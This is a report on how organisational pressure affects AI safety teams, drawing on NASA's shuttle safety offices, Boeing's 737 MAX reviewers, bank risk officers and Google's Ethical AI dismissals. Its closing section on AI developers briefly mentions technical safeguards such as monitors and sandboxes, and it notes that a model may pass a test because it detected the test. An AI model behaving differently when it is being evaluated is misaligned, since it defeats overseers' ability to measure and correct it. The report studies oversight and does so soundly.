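# Whether AI safety teams inside companies can keep their priorities under organisational pressure

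## What safety teams do, what presses on them and what can protect them

In this report, a safety team is any group that a developer of advanced AI employs to find, measure or reduce the harms its models could cause. One team may test whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon. Another may study why a model misleads its users, or write the conditions a model has to meet before customers get it. This work sometimes costs the employer money. A bad test result can delay a launch, and research that brings in no revenue uses chips that could have trained the next product.

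The question is whether safety teams keep their budget, authority and freedom to speak under organisational pressure. Ten cases bear on it, from the safety offices of NASA, the American space agency, to the dismissal of three safety researchers by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in October 2026. A team's mandate is the job the company gives it, together with the budget, access and authority to do that job. Organisational pressure is anything inside the company that makes the mandate harder or riskier to pursue, such as a launch date, a revenue target, competition for computing power or fear of dismissal.

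### The teams and where they sit

Alignment researchers study how to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend, and how to detect when it does not. Their results may reach a product years later or never. They usually work in the research division alongside the people who train the models, and share computing chips with them.

Dangerous-capability testers work much closer to the launch date. They test whether a model could help an attacker break into a network or make a weapon, or whether it could speed up AI development. OpenAI's Preparedness team does this work. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson who named the team's areas as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, and said that the research leads for all of them reported to the head of safety.

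Product safety teams deal with harm in products that people already use, such as abuse, biased results and filters that miss harmful content. They have names such as "responsible AI" and "trust and safety", and often depend on the product divisions whose work they check. Policy teams write the rules of use and the company's public commitments, and are commonly part of the legal or government relations department.

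An executive oversees all of these teams, and companies differ on who that should be. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, which relays a report by Wired, OpenAI placed its safety teams under a vice president responsible for both research and safety in July 2026. The chief research officer said the change would let safety work shape models earlier.

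### How pressure reaches a team

Much of what outsiders know about how pressure works day to day comes from interviews. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The interviewees dealt mainly with fairness and product harm, so applying the findings to teams that test for catastrophic risks takes some inference, but pressure seems to work similarly across teams. Hardly any of it depends on a hostile manager. The interviewees mostly described product staff as agreeable and glad to help.

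Budget and computing power come first, because without them a safety team can't produce findings for anyone to overrule. A company can stall the team's work without refusing a request, simply by giving the chips to another project for the quarter. Ali and colleagues describe ethics workers who had no money of their own to relabel a faulty dataset and had to persuade product teams to pay for it from project budgets. This left the funding decision to the people whom a bad result would delay.

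Safety teams also lose time. Testing comes at the end of development, so when training runs late and the launch date doesn't move, there is less time to test. In the interviews, product teams often called in responsible-AI staff only after they had trained a model, when the only options left were to rush or delay. Major model releases are already close together, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap at roughly 110 days, based on 2024 figures. Shorter tests also find fewer problems, which looks like good news on paper.

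A safety team may finish its tests and still fail to change the company's decision. Most safety teams advise, and few hold a release veto, the power to stop or delay a release. One former engineer told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement bore the burden of proving that the firm would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down, and never saw evidence that concrete. In a survey that Ali and colleagues cite, 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. Because this is a share of auditors, it doesn't measure how often good advice fails.

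The problem comes from what companies reward. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) lists the differing incentives of product teams and ethics teams among the obstacles found in earlier studies, and *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) links unclear mandates with ethics work that is left out of performance metrics. An engineer whose promotion depends on monthly users can fully agree with a safety review and still put off acting on it.

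Reorganisation is a less visible form of pressure. One of the interns in the study by Ali and colleagues had three bosses in three months. Staff without formal authority rely on people they know to get things done, and a reorganisation can suddenly break those relationships without any recorded decision against safety. Outsiders may be unable to establish that it happened. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Both accounts could contain some truth, since a team can keep its name and leaders while its members move elsewhere.

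Rules on information limit what safety teams can see and disclose. Internal access rules determine whether a tester sees the training records or only the finished model. Non-disclosure agreements and legal review determine what staff may publish or tell a regulator.

Fear of dismissal also puts pressure on safety staff, so companies need to dismiss people less often than one might think. An interviewee named Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his former employer, left when he realised that he would be the one to raise the alarm over a bad launch and would have no protection if he did. Companies record departures like his as ordinary resignations.

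### A worked example

A company can release a model it ought to hold back even when nobody misjudges the risk. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a new model has a 2% chance of causing $5bn of harm, and that another month of testing and repair would remove the danger but cost $60m in lost sales. The expected loss from releasing now is $100m (2% of $5bn), so the delay would leave everyone taken together $40m better off.

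Now suppose the decision belongs to a launch manager whose results bear the whole cost of delay but only half of any harm. The manager counts $50m of expected harm against $60m for the delay, and releases the model. Presenting the safety team's estimate better would not change this decision, because the manager already accepts the estimate in full. The manager would delay only if the risk were above 2.4%, when half the expected harm exceeds $60m. For everyone together, the break-even point is 1.2%, so at any risk between those two figures the manager releases a model that should have waited.

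The remedy depends on who bears the other half of the loss. If other departments of the company bear it, a chief executive or board that sees the full estimate will overrule the manager, so someone needs to get the estimate to them. If the public bears it, the board faces the same comparison as the manager, $50m against $60m. The decision will then change only when something makes the company pay for other people's losses, or when someone with a duty towards those people takes over the decision.

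A delay is not always worth its cost, though. If the extra month would only halve the risk, it would cost $60m to prevent $50m in expected harm. A team that is held responsible for harm but never for delay has reason to hold back a model at almost any risk above zero. That is a fair argument for giving safety staff a say in the decision but leaving the veto with someone who has to weigh both harm and delay.

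### What can protect a mandate

A written protocol is a published or internal document that states which tests, thresholds and safeguards a developer must have in place before it trains a model further, uses it or releases it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first published its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. Such a protocol lets people argue about what counts as too dangerous before a particular launch is at stake, but the managers who later come under pressure can usually amend it.

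An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Unlike a test done only for research, it informs a decision about the model. Developers can combine several results into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

A reporting line is the chain of managers a team answers to. These managers set the team's budget and can overrule it. In the worked example, the reporting line determines whose accounts include the safety team's estimate.

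Technical safeguards are protections in the model itself or in the systems around it, such as filters, access limits, monitors and sandboxes (sealed-off environments where a model can act without reaching the outside world). Unlike the other protections, they keep running after the people who built them have lost an argument or left the company, unless somebody switches them off. A monitor's usefulness depends on monitorability, which is how reliably people or programs can detect a model's misbehaviour from its written reasoning and actions.

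Company managers cannot remove structural protections alone. These protections include a board committee with power over releases, a trust's voting rights, a contract with an outsider, and a law. The contract may allow for an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the developer with access to internal systems and staff. Even these protections depend on information, because a committee can do little with its power if it hears about a danger only from the executives it oversees.

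The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines most of these protections. The European Commission explains that signing is voluntary for model providers and that one of the code's three chapters, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), deals with severe risks. Under a measure in the code's web edition, *AI Act Documents*, signatories commit to going ahead with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. They write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they must justify them and describe to the EU's AI Office how they reached the decision.

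Commitment 8 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* is the part most relevant to a safety team's daily work. Management bodies must ensure that people responsible for risk have the staff, money, information and computing power their responsibilities require. At least one senior executive must monitor risk and must not also run research or product development. A company can organise itself differently, but it is then no longer presumed to comply. Protection against dismissal is weaker. The Code lists not retaliating against staff who take well-founded concerns to the authorities among its example indicators of a healthy risk culture, but does not prohibit retaliation outright.

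### Three lines of defence

The division of roles in Commitment 8 resembles the "three lines of defence", an older scheme from risk management. Operating units make the product and manage its risks. A risk function supports, monitors and challenges them. Internal audit, which is independent of management, checks the work of both and reports to the board. The scheme probably dates from the late 1990s or early 2000s and spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

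*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI developer could apply the three lines of defense model. Research leads and product managers would own the risks of what they build, and an executive such as the chief technology officer would have final responsibility. Risk officers and the legal and compliance staff would form the risk function. Internal auditors would give the board information that does not pass through the executives. Schuett concluded from public documents that neither the big technology companies nor the smaller research laboratories had adopted the model at that time, although the big companies had internal audit departments.

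Schuett observes that technical safety, ethics and policy teams could be part of the risk function but rarely think of themselves as risk managers, and on balance he advises companies against giving them that role. This leaves them in an awkward position, because a team that builds a safeguard and then judges whether it is good enough is both doing an operating unit's work and checking it.

The scheme is widely used, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said that their organisation followed it. Critics say that companies have historically rewarded operating units for profit over caution, that risk staff sit too close to the people they should challenge, and that these staff may not realise they see only what the operating units choose to show them. In a later article, *Frontier AI developers need an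 internal audit function* (2023), Schuett conceded that senior management can capture the auditors too.

Gomez and colleagues found that the outside checks developers buy are mostly security certificates and tests of particular models. They found little evidence that anyone examines how a company as a whole makes its safety decisions. This is odd because, according to the same paper, an audit of release gates, escalation routes and override powers costs less than an audit of a model, delays launches less and stays valid longer.

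### Decoupling

A company can set up every one of these offices and carry on as before. The classic explanation comes from the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*. Organisations adopt departments and procedures partly because outsiders expect them to, and doing so brings legitimacy and resources whether or not it improves the work. Eventually the rules interfere with the work. Dropping them would damage the organisation's standing and enforcing them would make it less efficient, so it keeps the rules but lets daily practice diverge from them, which is called decoupling. The paper lists signs of this such as vague goals, missing data on results and ceremonial inspections, and gives the example of hospitals, which treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates.

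Decoupling differs from normalisation of deviance, in which staff gradually come to accept warning signs as ordinary. People in a decoupled organisation may be well aware that its practice does not match its rules.

Ali and colleagues applied the idea to technology companies and distinguished two forms: in the first, nobody follows the policy, and in the second, staff follow it faithfully but it has little effect on the outcome. An AI developer showing the second form would run every test in its protocol and release on the planned date whatever the results. This form is much harder to spot because the paperwork is complete. It is also to be expected where results are hard to measure, as they are in safety work, which succeeds when accidents don't happen.

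Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud, and they noted that committed people often make things work informally. A safety team with no formal authority may therefore have real influence through a respected leader or a sympathetic product manager, though only for as long as those people stay in their posts.

### Four questions for each case, and the limits of the evidence

Since titles and documents can mislead in both directions, the same questions apply to every case:

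1. What did the team hold, in budget, computing power, access, authority and freedom to speak?
2. Who could take it away, and did they need anyone else's consent?
3. What happened when keeping it was costly?
4. Could people outside the company tell?

A company can easily honour a safety team's mandate when little is at stake, so the most useful evidence comes from episodes in which a launch, a contract or a reputation was at risk. Disputes become public through resignations, leaks and lawsuits, but it doesn't make the news when a product manager reads a test result and agrees to wait two weeks. Known cases therefore include too many failures. But some failures also go unreported, such as a test that nobody had time to run, so the true proportion could be higher or lower than the record suggests.

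Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. Those who do speak, both former employees and company spokespeople, often have a stake in the story.

It is also hard to tell when a safety team has succeeded. When a developer postpones a release after safety tests, the tests may have caused the delay, or the model may have been slow, expensive or unfinished and the company may have cited safety because it sounds better. A good case for crediting the safety team would include a test result that came before the decision, a decision-maker who acted on it, and some sign that the company would otherwise have gone ahead with the release. Few public cases include all three.

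## Safety offices at NASA, Boeing and banks

Outsiders rarely see the files of an AI company's safety team. Space agencies, aircraft makers and banks have employed people to challenge dangerous decisions for much longer, and after disasters investigators could read the memos and question the managers. Those records can be used to test the common proposal to protect safety staff by making them independent of the people they check. Independence can mean that safety staff are funded separately, report to someone else, or control a decision that the managers under pressure can't take back.

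### NASA's silent safety programme

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because rubber O-ring seals failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, heard many hours of testimony before it noticed that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. On the evening before the launch, managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center held a teleconference with Thiokol, the maker of the boosters, and nobody thought to invite a safety representative. The team that made the main decisions during the countdown had no safety representative either.

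Reporting lines explain part of this silence. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality assurance answered to the director who oversaw development of the shuttle hardware. At the Kennedy launch site, most safety offices answered to the supervisors who prepared the shuttle for flight. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety overall and had a staff of 20, but their work on shuttle reliability and quality added up to about a third of one job, with one person spending a quarter of his time on it and another a tenth.

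The safety staff also lacked information, and were partly to blame for it. In 1983 the safety director at the Johnson Space Center submitted a change meant to streamline the reporting rules. After that change, Marshall no longer had to report flight safety problems to the shuttle programme's managers. Over the first nine flights, engineers had found one damaged O-ring in the type of joint that later failed. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last, more than half the missions had such damage. Nobody had assembled this data, which Marshall's quality director told the commission "jumps off the page" once somebody does.

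After one flight in 1985, Marshall placed a launch constraint on the next six missions. A constraint is a formal finding that a problem is serious enough to justify not launching. Marshall told nobody outside the centre, and the flights went ahead.

Independence alone might not have prevented the Challenger disaster, because the safety offices were also short of staff and data. NASA had cut the offices after declaring the shuttle "operational", reasoning that routine flights needed less checking.

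### Normalisation of deviance

The best-known account of why NASA managers kept launching despite damaged seals is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. She argued that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and did not think they were gambling. Each time the seals came back damaged, engineers studied the damage, found a reason to think the joint would still hold, and recorded the risk as acceptable. The next flight returned safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis, and everyone came to expect damage that the original design did not allow for. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

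The Rogers Commission described much the same sequence in its history of the joint but judged it more harshly. The Commission said managers at NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the fault, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk, while NASA played it down in briefings.

Vaughan's account makes independence look both more useful and harder to achieve. A safety engineer who sat through every earlier review has accepted the same small steps as everyone else, no matter who employs the engineer. An outsider has not accepted those steps, but may know too little about seals to object.

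The idea is also easier to apply after an accident than before one. Every organisation that runs complicated machines tolerates some anomalies, and most of these never kill anybody. A partial solution is to write down beforehand what result would be surprising. NASA had such numbers. Before the flight that led to the launch constraint, engineers projected erosion of at most 0.070 inches on the main seal of a nozzle joint. They later measured 0.171 inches, more than twice the projected maximum, but the people who had made the forecast kept the authority to decide what that meant.

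### Columbia and the money behind the safety offices

In July 1986 NASA created a safety office at headquarters, as the Rogers Commission had recommended. Seventeen years later a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that managers had come to see foam strikes as a maintenance issue after 22 years in which shuttles survived them.

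This time safety staff belonged to the groups that assessed the debris and managed the mission, but they were largely silent. When the engineers assessing the damage asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, programme managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The board called this an inversion of the burden of proof, because in a healthy safety culture the managers would have had to prove that the shuttle was safe.

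The board attributed much of the silence to how safety work was funded. The headquarters office set policy but had no direct authority over safety staff elsewhere. Programmes "bought" safety services from the centres, so the shuttle programme decided how much checking it would pay for. Congress's auditors had warned about this in 1990 and recommended central funding, which NASA never introduced. One division chief at Johnson represented his centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters at once, and before each launch he ran a review in which he had to independently assess his own activities.

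The shuttle had 4,222 listed items whose failure could destroy the vehicle and its crew. NASA had meanwhile granted waivers for 3,233 of them, formally allowing them to fly without meeting the requirement. More than a third of the waivers had gone ten years without review.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to waive them. It would decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. In Warwick's report for FlightGlobal, board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own funding and direct authority over the programme's safety staff.

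Under this plan a programme manager could still cancel a flight or spend more on it, but could no longer relax the standard in order to fly. The authority's power would be narrower than a general right to stop work but probably more useful, because the authority would use it routinely and wouldn't have to confront the manager on launch day.

The board took its models from the US Navy's reactor and submarine programmes and from the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks rockets for the Air Force. Rockets that Aerospace verified failed 2.9% of the time, against 14.6% for commercial launches. But the Air Force also bought different rockets and spent more on them, so checking can't account for the whole difference.

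### What NASA did with the proposal

NASA at first adopted a design close to the board's. According to Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005), the agency gave its chief engineer an independently managed and funded role in approving launches. The chief engineer delegated this authority to named experts, called warrant holders. They drew on a shared pool of funds and had as much say as programme managers on human safety. NASA also set up an engineering and safety centre to run its own tests and analyses.

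The warrant system was short-lived. In 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, began to move technical authority back into the existing engineering departments and their normal chain of command. The separate corps of warrant holders disappeared, but some of the protection survived. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains that people who hold the authority get their funding independently of any programme, and that disputes can go up both chains of command to the administrator.

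The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing another crew, but this is weak evidence that it had become safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about two in three, or (111/113)^22.

NASA hired both Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station so that it would not depend on one company. In June 2024, several thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule failed as it approached the station with two astronauts aboard. When NASA published an independent investigation in February 2026, its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency had let its goal of having two providers influence engineering and operational decisions.

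One staff member told the investigators, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed" (Spaceflight Now, *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight*, 2026). Wattles (2026), in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'*, reported that NASA had at first let the programme in charge of Starliner investigate itself.

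Two older problems also returned. Thrusters had already failed on an uncrewed test flight, and Isaacman said, according to Aerospace America, that earlier inquiries often stopped before finding a cause and sometimes accepted a fault as unexplained. NASA had also bought the capsule under a hands-off contract, which left the agency knowing too little about the design to certify it confidently. Separate funding doesn't help safety engineers much if they can't examine the design.

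NASA did make one expensive decision in favour of safety. It sent the Starliner capsule home empty and kept the two astronauts in orbit until a SpaceX craft brought them back, 286 days after launch. No astronauts will board Starliner again until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026). NASA could still refuse a crewed landing once the hardware had visibly failed, but it had done much less about the warnings before launch.

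### Boeing's employees with two masters

Boeing paid safety reviewers whose authority came from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. The FAA doesn't have the staff to check every part of a design, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. It used to appoint these employees and deal with them directly. Since 2009 it has instead authorised a unit within Boeing, and the company has chosen and managed the unit's members. At the time of the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 members and the FAA office supervising it had about 45 staff.

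The MAX was an update of an old airliner, and Boeing wanted it quickly because Airbus already had a rival on sale. Boeing also wanted pilots to move to the new model without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1m per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. New software called MCAS could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. It did so in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

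The House transportation committee's report *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot judged that the result could have been catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test result, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency.

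Boeing had surveyed these employees about pressure in 2016, while certification was under way. Of those who answered, 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Official complaints are therefore a poor guide to how common the pressure was, because people who fear reporting it don't file them. The survey can't show that pressure changed any particular approval, though, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer.

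In 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure its members were independent enough. The FAA interviewed 32 members that year, and 35% described conflicting pressures or other obstacles to independent work. With so few interviews, the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half, even if the FAA had picked the people at random.

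Moving every approval to government staff would not have removed the problem entirely, because a regulator that depends on a company for information and constantly hears about its delivery dates can come under pressure too. The House committee also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, including one about protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris.

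A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the members of the unit and forbids company managers to interfere with their work. An expert panel that Congress had required reported in 2024, after more than 250 interviews and a review of over 4,000 pages of company documents. It found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate against reviewers, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide whom the company furloughs first. Managers could do this even though the reviewers had kept their formal authority throughout.

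### Chief risk officers at banks

A single disaster can show how a safety office failed, but finding out whether firms with stronger offices do better on average requires comparing many firms. Banks allow that comparison because there are many of them, they publish accounts, and the crisis of 2007–2008 hit them all at about the same time. The relevant executive is the chief risk officer, who leads the risk function in the three-lines-of-defence scheme.

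In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied just over 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They built an index of the risk function's standing within each bank. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people and was highly paid relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee had experienced members and met often. The main outcome was tail risk, measured as a bank's average share-price loss on its worst 5% of trading days in a year.

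During the crisis, banks that had scored higher beforehand had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk in the next.

Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid looked more directly at the reporting line in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012), using a sample of 372 American banks and measuring share returns and return on equity during the crisis. Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board did significantly better than those where the officer reported to the chief executive. The usual signs of good governance, such as many independent directors on the board, didn't help and were sometimes associated with worse results. Aebi and his co-authors suggested that boards had pushed for shareholder value before the crisis, and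 that the risks that seemed to create it turned out badly.

Neither study can show whether the risk officers caused the better results. A cautious bank may both avoid bad loans and appoint a powerful risk officer, who then gets credit for the bank's caution. Suppose that 50 cautious banks each lose 4% in a crisis and 50 aggressive ones each lose 10%, and that risk officers have no effect on these losses. If 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the aggressive ones have strong risk officers, banks with strong officers lose 5.2% on average and the others lose 8.8%, a gap of 3.6 percentage points that the officers did not cause.

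Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by comparing the same bank in different years, which removes any permanent differences in caution between banks. Changes in a bank's caution over time can still distort the results, as when a new chief executive hires a stronger risk officer and sells the riskiest loans in the same year. Share prices also reflect shareholders' losses but leave out most of the losses to depositors, taxpayers and the wider economy.

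In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin (2017) found that large American banks went on to hold more of the newer, riskier kinds of derivatives after appointing a chief risk officer. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on some other asset or event. The researchers propose two mechanisms. Many of the new officers saw their task as earning the best return for a given level of risk, so they regarded complex derivatives as a useful tool. The appointment may also have made traders less careful, because policing risk now seemed to be somebody else's job. They called this second effect organisational licensing, by analogy with the psychological finding that people who have just done something virtuous may feel freer to misbehave.

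The causation could be reversed here too, because a bank that planned to expand in derivatives had good reason to hire a risk officer first, partly to reassure regulators.

The three studies conflict less than they seem to. Pernell and her co-authors studied what happened after a bank created the post, while the other two mostly examined how much standing the risk function had and whom its head reported to. A powerful risk officer may well restrain a bank, while a weak one gives it cover for taking risks. None of the three studies proves this, but it fits the evidence from NASA, which created a safety office in 1986 and left the programmes in control of the money.

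### What carries over to AI developers

An AI safety team that needs a product division's computing power to run its tests has almost the same funding problem as the NASA centres that sold safety services to the shuttle programme. A separate budget would help, but Boeing's case suggests that it also matters who controls pay, promotion and redundancies. Evaluators with the formal power to fail a model could still come under pressure if the executive in charge of the launch ranks them at the end of the year.

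The Columbia board's main idea also applies well to AI companies. AI developers write thresholds into their protocols, and someone has to decide whether a surprising test result crosses one and whether the company may proceed anyway. If the people who want to launch make that decision, they are granting their own waivers. A technical authority inside an AI company would control the thresholds and report to someone with no launch date to meet. This would also slow normalisation of deviance, because each exception would need approval from someone who gained nothing from it.

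Organisational licensing is also a risk at AI companies, although nobody has measured it there. Engineers who know that a dedicated team will test the model may look less hard for problems themselves.

Safety staff in the older industries had support from outside regulators, which their counterparts at AI developers mostly lack. The FAA had the power to ground the 737 MAX and used it. Bank examiners, whom some people propose as a model for AI evaluators, can demand internal records and order changes. Safety staff could therefore warn managers that a regulator would reject a decision, which is more likely to persuade them than a warning about a danger nobody has seen. Since regulators also missed the problems with the MAX's software and the loans behind the financial crisis, they are better seen as support for internal safety staff than as a replacement.

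A useful accident record is harder for AI developers to build. NASA had measurements from two dozen flights of essentially the same booster, and plotting them would have revealed the trend. AI developers record incidents, but each new model is partly a new design, so ten months without an incident on the last model may be weak evidence that the next one is safe. Even the shuttle's long record was not enough to establish whether the reforms after Columbia had worked.

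Engineers at NASA and Thiokol argued about what seal erosion meant, but they agreed on how to measure it in inches. AI researchers have no comparable measure of whether a model would deceive its operators, and a model that passes a test may have behaved differently because it detected the test. An independent authority at an AI company would therefore spend much of its time on judgements that a determined manager could reasonably dispute. This would make one power on the Columbia board's list, deciding what counts as an anomaly, more necessary than it was at NASA.

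## Google's Ethical AI team and DeepMind's bid for independence

Two groups at Google tried to keep some control over decisions about AI risk. The Ethical AI team, which studied harms in Google's own products, had no formal protection and lost both its leaders between December 2020 and February 2021. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years negotiating for separate legal status, and the talks ended without agreement in 2021.

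### A small team with a wide brief

Margaret Mitchell formed the Ethical AI team in 2017 inside Google Brain, the company's best-known AI laboratory, and Timnit Gebru joined her as co-leader a year later. The team had about a dozen members and mainly did research, according to *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021). Google's other responsible AI groups were tied more closely to its business priorities.

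The team did have real influence on some products. After one of its members spoke informally with an engineer, Gmail's suggested replies stopped assuming that engineers were men. The team also helped persuade Google to limit its face-recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs for almost any use. Google gave up potential revenue by accepting that limit.

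Gebru and Mitchell's Ethical AI team depended on goodwill for its influence. Mitchell sometimes wrote code for product teams herself because they had no engineers to spare for safeguards. In September 2020, 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Two other responsible-AI teams attended, but nobody from the Ethical AI team was invited.

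### The paper and the two-week rule

That autumn Gebru, Mitchell and three colleagues wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and one of Bender's students. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* reviewed earlier research on the energy that language models consume and on biases in training data too large for anyone to document. It contained no new experiments. It referred more than a dozen times to BERT, a language model that Google was already using in its search engine.

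In late November Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names, and gave her about a week. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, read her a list of objections that Kacholia had told him not to send. Gebru wrote a six-page reply without knowing who had objected. She then offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made future reviews more transparent. If not, she said, she would leave once her team was stable.

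The same day, Gebru emailed an internal list for women, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and urging colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity. Google ended her employment the next day. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces Gebru's email and the reply that Jeff Dean, head of Google's research division, sent to staff. Dean wrote that Google needed two weeks to review a paper, but that the authors had shared this one a day before the conference deadline and submitted it without waiting for comments. He also said the paper ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before starting it, sent a draft to more than 30 researchers, and waited two months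 for comments from public relations and policy.

Both accounts of the timing could be true, because telling colleagues about a draft is different from filing it for review. Dean also acknowledged in his email that somebody had approved the paper for submission, so the lapse wasn't entirely the authors' fault.

Google's account is less convincing on why the paper had to be withdrawn. Authors can add missing citations in an afternoon, and Gebru had asked how to revise the paper. Other Google researchers told Simonite that AI papers often drew internal objections, but that authors could usually resolve them. The conference's reviewers later accepted the paper.

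Google may not have stopped the paper to protect its search business. Gebru had clashed with managers for two years over the treatment of women and Black employees, and Google said managers withheld details because they feared she would spread them around the company. Some colleagues suspected a turf war with the other responsible-AI teams. Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper or why. Dean and Kacholia made the final decision, and Google's process let them keep the objectors' names from the authors.

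### Reviewing research for its tone

Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (Dave and Dastin, 2020) describes a review that Google required, in addition to the two-week rule, for papers on listed subjects. These included China, the oil industry, location data, recommendation systems and bias in Google's own services. Three employees told Reuters that the policy had begun in June 2020.

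Silicon UK's *Google Asked AI Researchers To Strike Positive Tone* reports that Google researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations staff about a list of topics. The list covered the core work of the Ethical AI team, whose job was to find bias in Google's services. In at least three cases, according to the article, Google asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light. One senior manager told researchers writing about recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from real challenges.

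Companies have good reasons to review papers before publication, since a paper can reveal a trade secret or contain a mistake. But accuracy and tone need different reviewers, and Google's process let staff who protected Google's image influence how researchers described the company's faults.

Before joining Google, Gebru worked in a Microsoft research group. While there, in 2018, she and Joy Buolamwini, a student at MIT, published evidence that face-analysis services from IBM and Microsoft were highly inaccurate for Black women. Gebru had given her bosses little notice that the study covered Microsoft. A product manager questioned her about it, and then the laboratory put press coverage of the study on its homepage. Simonite notes that Microsoft kept its research division fairly isolated from the business to give researchers freedom. One case isn't enough to show that this isolation protected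 Gebru, and face analysis mattered less to Microsoft than search did to Google. Still, she could publish unwelcome results there even though the laboratory had no special legal status.

### Mitchell's dismissal and Google's changes

After Gebru left, Mitchell wrote a script to search her work email for notes she had kept on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential documents out of the company. Her lawyers said Google had dismissed her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Here too, both accounts could be true, because an employer can enforce a genuine rule against someone it already wants to dismiss.

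Thousands of Google employees and outside researchers signed an open letter about Gebru's departure. Fortune (2020) reported that the signatories called on the managers to explain how they had reviewed the paper, and on Google Research to make an "unequivocal commitment to research integrity and academic freedom".

When Google announced its changes in early 2021, Dean said he was sorry the company had not handled the matter more sensitively. Google put all its responsible-AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak, and made progress on diversity part of senior executives' performance reviews. It also promised researchers firmer guidance on its research priorities. A Google source told Simonite that this guidance meant more input from lawyers and product teams on projects that touched sensitive or commercial topics.

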